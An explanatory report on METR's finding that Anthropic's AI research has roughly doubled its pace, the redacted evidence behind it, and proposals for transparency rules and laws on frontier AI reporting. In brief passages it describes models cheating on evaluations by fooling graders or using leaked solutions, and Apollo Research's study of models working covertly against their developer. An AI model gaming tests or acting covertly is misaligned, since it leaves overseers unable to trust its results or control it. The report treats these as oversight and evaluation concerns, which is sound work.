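Model 4 scored 178.6 on the AECI, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest public model METR compared it with, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). The recent trend on METR's chart rises about 29 points a year, so the 4.1-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. At the slower pace before October 2025, it would have equaled more than three months.

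METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. To compare internal and public models on one timeline, METR dated each internal model by when most employees got access to it.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

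METR's overall judgment also draws on the private evidence. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. This judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can grade.

METR gives reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Performance may also have improved more on easily graded tasks than on messier work. But the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives the example of mathematics, where scores have not risen much faster even though models have begun to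 solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### What public models show

The acceleration is easier to dispute if only public models are counted. Mowshowitz says those models can validly be read as showing that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier Claude models, and a bigger run can raise scores once without changing how fast later models improve. According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord allows for such a jump and gets an acceleration of only about 1.4 times.

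A one-time jump in scores and a lasting change of pace look much alike at first. Results from later models are needed to tell them apart, because after a jump the scores should go back to rising at the old rate. The three internal models add a few months of development to the record, and they made a lasting change look more plausible to METR. They raised the numerical estimate less dramatically. The figure of 1.7 times that Anthropic had reported in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 is well inside METR's interval, and Infobae says METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models.

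LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways, including once without the internal models. dprkay found that Model 2 and the early Model 3 were only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress. A jump with Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fitted the data quite well. That acceleration is substantial but smaller than METR's central estimate, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine how much of the progress to attribute to the jump.

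Other outsiders found the change of pace without any internal data. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary ECI.

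This is compatible with Epoch AI's data, in which progress in the best public models sped up around 2024 and not again, because Epoch AI's trend follows whichever lab holds the record. In nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI roughly doubled its pace in 2024 and took over the frontier, while Anthropic continued at its earlier rate. Anthropic roughly doubled its own pace a year later, but this only brought it level with OpenAI, so the record did not accelerate again. Someone who tracks only the record can therefore miss an acceleration at a lab that is catching up, even if that lab releases every model promptly.

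Some well-informed people had seen the public evidence and still expected a result far from METR's. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and he called the assessment a big update. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was accelerating their research.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the steeper trend. Anthropic used more compute each year, but the earlier trend already included steady growth in compute, so only faster growth could help explain the change.

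METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, though it calls this estimate subjective and very uncertain. If Anthropic is now moving 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be moving about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR thinks other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on its size.

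The timing offers some support, since the scores began to rise faster in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR gave little weight to the informal polls in which staff estimated that they had become about 12 times as productive.

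Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. But 80,000 Hours reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish, under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. If that share keeps growing, an estimate of AI's contribution in October will soon be out of date.

nostalgebraist suggests a different cause. OpenAI's pace doubled when it began training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning, before coding agents were good enough to help much with research. Anthropic's later doubling could be the same change arriving a year late. This explains the similar size of the two accelerations without any need for AI to have done the research. METR's evidence is better suited to testing the idea than public scores are, because it includes Anthropic's records of progress in reinforcement learning. METR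 still concluded that AI was the main cause by October 2026, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so readers can't see how METR ruled out this explanation.

### The August risk report

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The company had become less confident of this judgment because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026).

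METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but didn't show how close it was to two.

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No existing measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2, since METR's later interval was more than one point wide. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research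 group says*.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for what the policy calls dramatic acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against model theft, and closer monitoring of its own AI development, by the time it reaches that point.

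METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's position shifted during November. In a filing for its stock market listing early that month, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, judged from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic still concluded in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not trigger its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz argued that nobody could be confident of that after METR's findings. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since stated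 in another filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

METR had already found fault with Anthropic's evidence when it reviewed the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and, in summarizing it, had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on later evidence, including its tests of the model.

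### What METR could not publish

METR submitted an assessment of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR could say when evidence had been removed and whether a finding depended on it, but could not always describe what was missing, because some descriptions would have revealed the redacted information.

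METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR is not confident of this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge whether METR's latest view is likely to last.

METR has worked under different terms on other projects. For the much lighter *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read only the company's internal report.

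| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | The company's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Review and approval of the post | METR did not change its conclusions |
| Anthropic, misalignment review | The internal risk report | Veto or redaction | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
| Anthropic, research acceleration | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

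METR did its OpenAI evaluation under a standard non-disclosure agreement. The two organizations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text for confidential information but not judge METR's conclusions. OpenAI could still have blocked some of those conclusions, so outside readers have to trust the company's restraint as well as METR's judgment. For the November assessment, however, METR had an agreed right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, so readers at least know that much of the evidence is missing.

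Even with these rights, METR saw only what Anthropic chose to provide. The company withheld some information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics. METR says this happened in only a few cases and that Anthropic shared much more than it had expected.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons, and said that many of METR's conclusions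 matched his own.

METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said the public now had to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal. Brinsa objected that although METR controlled the conclusions, Anthropic controlled the evidence. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted assessment to none. He also backed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which could give lawmakers the full text without giving it to rival labs.

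McCandlish's argument is stronger for training methods, which a competitor could copy, than for figures that show only how fast the models are improving. Anthropic published its pretraining losses a month later, including one for an internal model, so it evidently decided that at least some measurements of unreleased models were safe to share.

The redactions also complicate the dispute over Ord's estimate. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence for its conclusion, and that the benchmark scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a reason to give METR's conclusion more weight than the AECI chart alone would justify. But critics can't examine the redacted evidence, and there is no similar assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind for comparison.

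## Reporting rules that would make tracking more reliable

Anthropic's redactions show that evidence about unreleased models is hard to get. Many errors in published scores are easier to fix, because the lab already has the missing information and only has to publish it. Researchers and evaluators have proposed these rules.

| Rule | Error it would catch | Main cost | Who follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
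| Full test settings with every score | Comparing harnesses or effort levels instead of models | Staff time | Some outside testers, labs rarely |
| A public log of changed scores | Replacing a score without notice | Almost nothing | Anthropic and Epoch AI in part |
| Results for the version customers get | Promoting a stronger model than the one on sale | Rerunning tests just before launch | Labs unevenly |
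| Benchmarks chosen in advance | Publishing only the wins | Being tied to tests that go stale | Trackers that run a fixed set |
| Early access for independent testers | Having no outside result at launch | A week or more, and a risk of leaks | OpenAI and Anthropic for some models |
| Disclosure of internal models and compute | Missing a change of pace that release delays hide | Telling rivals where the lab stands | OpenAI and Anthropic in part |

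### Full test settings

Anthropic has changed how it runs SWE-bench Verified with nearly every release. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems, with three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4 it used all 500, dropped the planning tool and turned reasoning off. With Claude Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, then cut that to five for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. OpenAI averaged four trials on the 477 problems it used. A chart combining these scores would therefore reflect changes in procedure as well as changes in the models.

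STREAM, a 2025 standard, is a checklist of what a developer should report about a test. Its first version covers only chemical and biological tests, but most of its criteria would suit any benchmark. The checklist includes the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation method, the number of runs, the uncertainty and a human score for comparison. Some of its 28 criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

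*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM reporting standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave some or all of the required details. Reporting on individual tests was much less complete. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 criteria for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5.

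No report met the other seven criteria, which include giving a sample question, fully describing the elicitation and stating what result would prove the lab's conclusion wrong. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed, so the average report was probably worse.

One of their cases shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI ran a virology test in which the model picks the single right answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But only a reader who knew both formats could have seen that the format might explain the tie.

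Evaluation Cards, from Reuel and colleagues, are meant for benchmarks of every kind. Their fields cover a test's design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication, and are based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with people who use the results. A card records settings such as temperature, maximum answer length, prompt template and reasoning. It also links each score to the exact subtask and scoring rule. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version that Artificial Analysis ran.

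People have seldom filled in such forms by hand, so software fills in most of an Evaluation Card from existing records. It can't recover settings that nobody published, and for the median benchmark only 10.7% of the fields had an entry. Labs would still have to release their settings, which would take little work because their testing software usually records them already. But a lab may regard its best prompts and harness as commercial secrets.

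Testers should also report how they handled cheating. NIST's testing centre defines evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it. It distinguishes finding a leaked solution from fooling the grader with work that doesn't do the task. A shared definition lets two testers count the same thing, but they must also say what they did with the runs where they found cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that decision alone changed METR's estimate of the model's time horizon from 11 hours to more than 270.

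### Changes, versions and choice of tests

When OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's launch page, outsiders could reconstruct the changes only from archived copies. With a dated log of the old score, the new score and the reason for each change, readers could have seen the changes immediately and identified news stories that used outdated figures. Anthropic already includes a changelog in some of its system cards, and Epoch AI labels its corrected FrontierMath problems as a second version. Readers would also need the settings of both runs to judge whether the new score is the better measurement.

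A rule that labs report results for the version they sell would have put the released o3's 10% on FrontierMath next to the 25% for another version. Labs could still publish what a more expensive or experimental version can do, under a separate label. Timing is the main difficulty, because the weeks before a launch are hectic and the final checkpoint may arrive after most of the tests have run. A lab could reasonably post the final version's results a week or two after launch, as long as it marked the earlier ones as provisional. For models with safeguards like Fable 5's, labs should also report the share of answers that a fallback model supplied.

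Requiring labs to choose benchmarks in advance would address selective reporting. If two equally good models take 20 tests and chance decides each one, each model will win about ten. If one lab then publishes only its wins, its model appears to have won every test, although every score is accurate. Labs would also have to choose the test settings in advance, since they could otherwise run each test at several effort levels and keep the best result.

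Neither reporting standard fully covers this. Evaluation Cards don't include commitments made before a run, leaving those to separate preregistration systems, where researchers file their plans before seeing any data. Labs following STREAM report whether they registered in advance what would disprove their conclusions, but aren't asked to name their tests. The trackers Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis come closest, because they choose the tests themselves and apply them to every lab.

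A fixed list of benchmarks can commit labs to reporting a faulty test. This would have happened to a lab that had promised to report SWE-bench Verified or the replacement OpenAI recommended for it. Letting labs drop a benchmark if they publish an explanation would solve most of this problem, though a lab that drops only the tests where it trails competitors will still look suspicious.

### Independent tests before launch

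Most comparisons between models spread in the first days after a launch, when the lab's own numbers may be the only ones available. Early access lets outside evaluators publish their results at launch too. METR's *Updates* page lists pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026 but none of a Google or Meta model, although METR studied both companies' internal models that spring. METR has also helped write AEF-1, a standard on evaluators' independence, access and transparency, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

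A more ambitious proposal would have outside organisations run launch benchmarks instead of the labs. A lab would send a checkpoint to one of these organisations at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted. The testers would run them by a standard method and commit to publishing the results on launch day. A lab that thought the standard harness unfair could have its own harness tested as well, with both scores published, as ARC Prize already does. Labs could also submit their private benchmarks, so that rivals' models could be tested on them without anyone seeing the questions.

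Car-safety ratings and financial audits are models for such rules. Euro NCAP has crash-tested new cars by a common method since 1997. Manufacturers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Participation is voluntary, but good ratings help sell cars. Euro NCAP also revises its tests and says which ratings can't be compared because they come from different periods, something AI benchmark maintainers often fail to do. In the United States, companies' accounts follow common principles, and Congress created a public board to oversee the auditors in 2002, after a series of corporate scandals.

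AI models are harder to test than cars because a lab can alter a model after it has been tested, either before or after launch. Testers would therefore have to repeat some of the tests through ordinary customer accounts, as Artificial Analysis does. Labs also have little reason to volunteer for testing while unclear numbers make all of them look better, but large buyers could change that by requiring independent scores before they sign a contract. Until such testing organisations exist, the labs could agree on shared settings for public benchmarks and rerun their older models with those settings.

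### Internal models and compute

Trackers could learn a good deal if labs reported, for each internal model, the date staff got access, the date customers got access, and the model's score on a common index. The dates would show whether the delay before release was growing, and so whether progress inside labs was accelerating more than was visible from public releases.

METR has argued for something similar since January 2025, when it published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. In that post, METR asks labs to disclose dangerous capabilities and their policies for internal use, even for models they never release, though it accepts that openness sometimes conflicts with security. That March, in its *AI Action Plan comment* to the US government, METR asked officials to prepare for mandatory reporting of training runs and deployments above a certain size, and to measure how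 far AI had automated research inside the leading labs.

According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR proposes tiers of disclosure in a later note, under which a lab could give the most sensitive facts to a government body, an outside researcher or a trusted intermediary instead of the public. METR acknowledges that reporting duties could discourage labs from looking for risks. That danger seems greater for tests of hazardous abilities than for general benchmarks, since labs have commercial reasons to know how good their models are.

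Labs now disclose less about compute, though *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that they still tended to publish evaluations of their models' abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released their pretraining losses, but not the training compute of their recent flagship models.

### What the law requires

None of the main AI laws requires labs to publish capability scores that outsiders can compare. Europe's law comes closest, but labs give the information to regulators. The American state laws concern catastrophic risk.

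| Law or policy | Status in December 2026 | Models covered | Capability scores | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Regulators can request them | Regulators can request it |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance | The same | Risk-related results go to the EU's AI Office | Included in a form for regulators |
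| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments only | No duty to publish |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Risk assessments only | No duty to publish |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | The most capable models | Government testing before release | Details withheld |

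Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to document the model's training, testing and "the results of its evaluation". An annex also requires the compute used and the training time. This duty covers capability as well as risk, so a European regulator can obtain many of the facts that trackers have to estimate. The public gets only a summary of the training data.

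Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to be a potential systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing a systemic risk. Most open-source models below it are exempt from the documentation duty, so an open-weight model trained with roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as DeepSeek-V3 was, could be exempt. European regulators may therefore have the least information about models that are notable for using little compute.

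The Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Before signatories put a high-risk model on the European market, they must send the AI Office a report on it, and they must normally use independent external evaluators. The code says evaluators need appropriate access to the model but doesn't define what that means in practice. It calls for public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

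California's SB 53 requires developers to publish more. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report covering basics such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, so SB 53 is one of the few laws that cover unreleased models. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years and, where possible, describe what it removed and why.

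California's law prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover a misleading score on a mathematics benchmark, which would fall under general advertising and securities laws. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents to the state.

California's threshold may already be too high, because according to McCandlish most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below it. If his figure includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts, those models would not have needed a transparency report under the law. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less forthcoming lab could publish nothing. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold will also cover fewer of the capable models. California's technology department has to recommend updates to these definitions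 every year, starting in January 2027.

Outsiders can't easily tell which developers have crossed a compute threshold. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for GPT-4's training compute is wide enough to include both the European and Californian thresholds.

Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one but has not done so. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have overridden much state law. Because of this, Mowshowitz did not think the bill was clearly better than passing nothing (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

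The June 2026 order asks labs to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare, the order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Because the White House still hasn't released its testing framework, outsiders don't know which tests the government runs or what result would delay a launch. Even if the arrangement works well, it adds no scores to the public record.

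### The White House Accords and embedded evaluators

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says labs also agreed under it to establish safety standards and best practices. Both commitments concern safety, so a lab could keep them without publishing comparable capability scores.

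Anthropic went further in October 2026 by inviting evaluators to work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
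| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Same as the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Excluding architecture matters for tracking because the standard formula for training compute requires the number of active parameters, which is part of the architecture.

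A day before the announcement, METR had published its own rules for such work. It wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and the right to tell readers about limits on its access, whether a company redacted anything, and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material. METR relied on these rules in its November assessment of Anthropic.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to study whether models could work covertly against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,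 Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but pointed out that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

### Objections to disclosure

Labs object mainly that disclosure helps competitors. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses, Pachocki wrote that the figures gave rivals "a clearer picture of where we stand" but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's record on AI policy, argued that OpenAI's decision showed such numbers could not be very sensitive. The decision is at least evidence that one lab considered the competitive disadvantage acceptable. A rival learns from a loss curve how fast it has to move, though not how to do it, and that knowledge could itself intensify a race.

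Sharing secrets with evaluators instead of the public reduces this problem, but it creates more places where the secrets can leak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the strictest limiting information to a small internal group. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed its public systems in the other. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with employee-level access to several labs would be a much more attractive target.

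Another drawback of tiered disclosure is that if only evaluators see the evidence, everyone else has to accept their judgment, even though the methods for judging AI risk are still immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop this way. She notes that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Unlike financial auditors, who can check accounts against agreed principles, AI evaluators often have to decide what the principles should be, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it.

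Securities law is a newer obstacle. After Anthropic listed its shares, it entered a quiet period lasting until December 14, during which a company limits its public statements. Section 11 of the US Securities Act also makes a company liable if its registration statement omits an important fact. Mowshowitz explains that if Anthropic published a striking new measurement, investors could ask why it was missing from the filing. Anthropic published its loss curve ten days before the quiet period was due to end, so the law evidently did not forbid it. Listing also forces some disclosure, such as the warning in Anthropic's filing about dramatic acceleration.

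Cost is a weak objection to reporting settings and logs, but a stronger one to independent tests, because ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost tens of thousands of dollars each and expert graders are also expensive. A shortage of qualified evaluators may be a tighter limit than money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If every lab had to wait for a qualified evaluator before each launch, the queue could delay releases or lead to hurried tests.

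Evaluators also depend on the labs they assess. Anthropic requires them to be independent, which rules out owning its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and a lab can decline to invite one back. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors. Company-funded testing bodies could be safer if no single funder were essential and no lab had a seat on the board, but a regulator would still have to check their work, as the American audit board does.

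METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* openly describes how this dependence affected its study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR offered the companies a "silent exit option", which apparently would have let one withdraw without public notice. It set itself a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities. METR stands by its conclusions, and these concessions may have been necessary to get four rivals to take part. But METR had access to all four companies' best internal models and chose not to help readers rank them.
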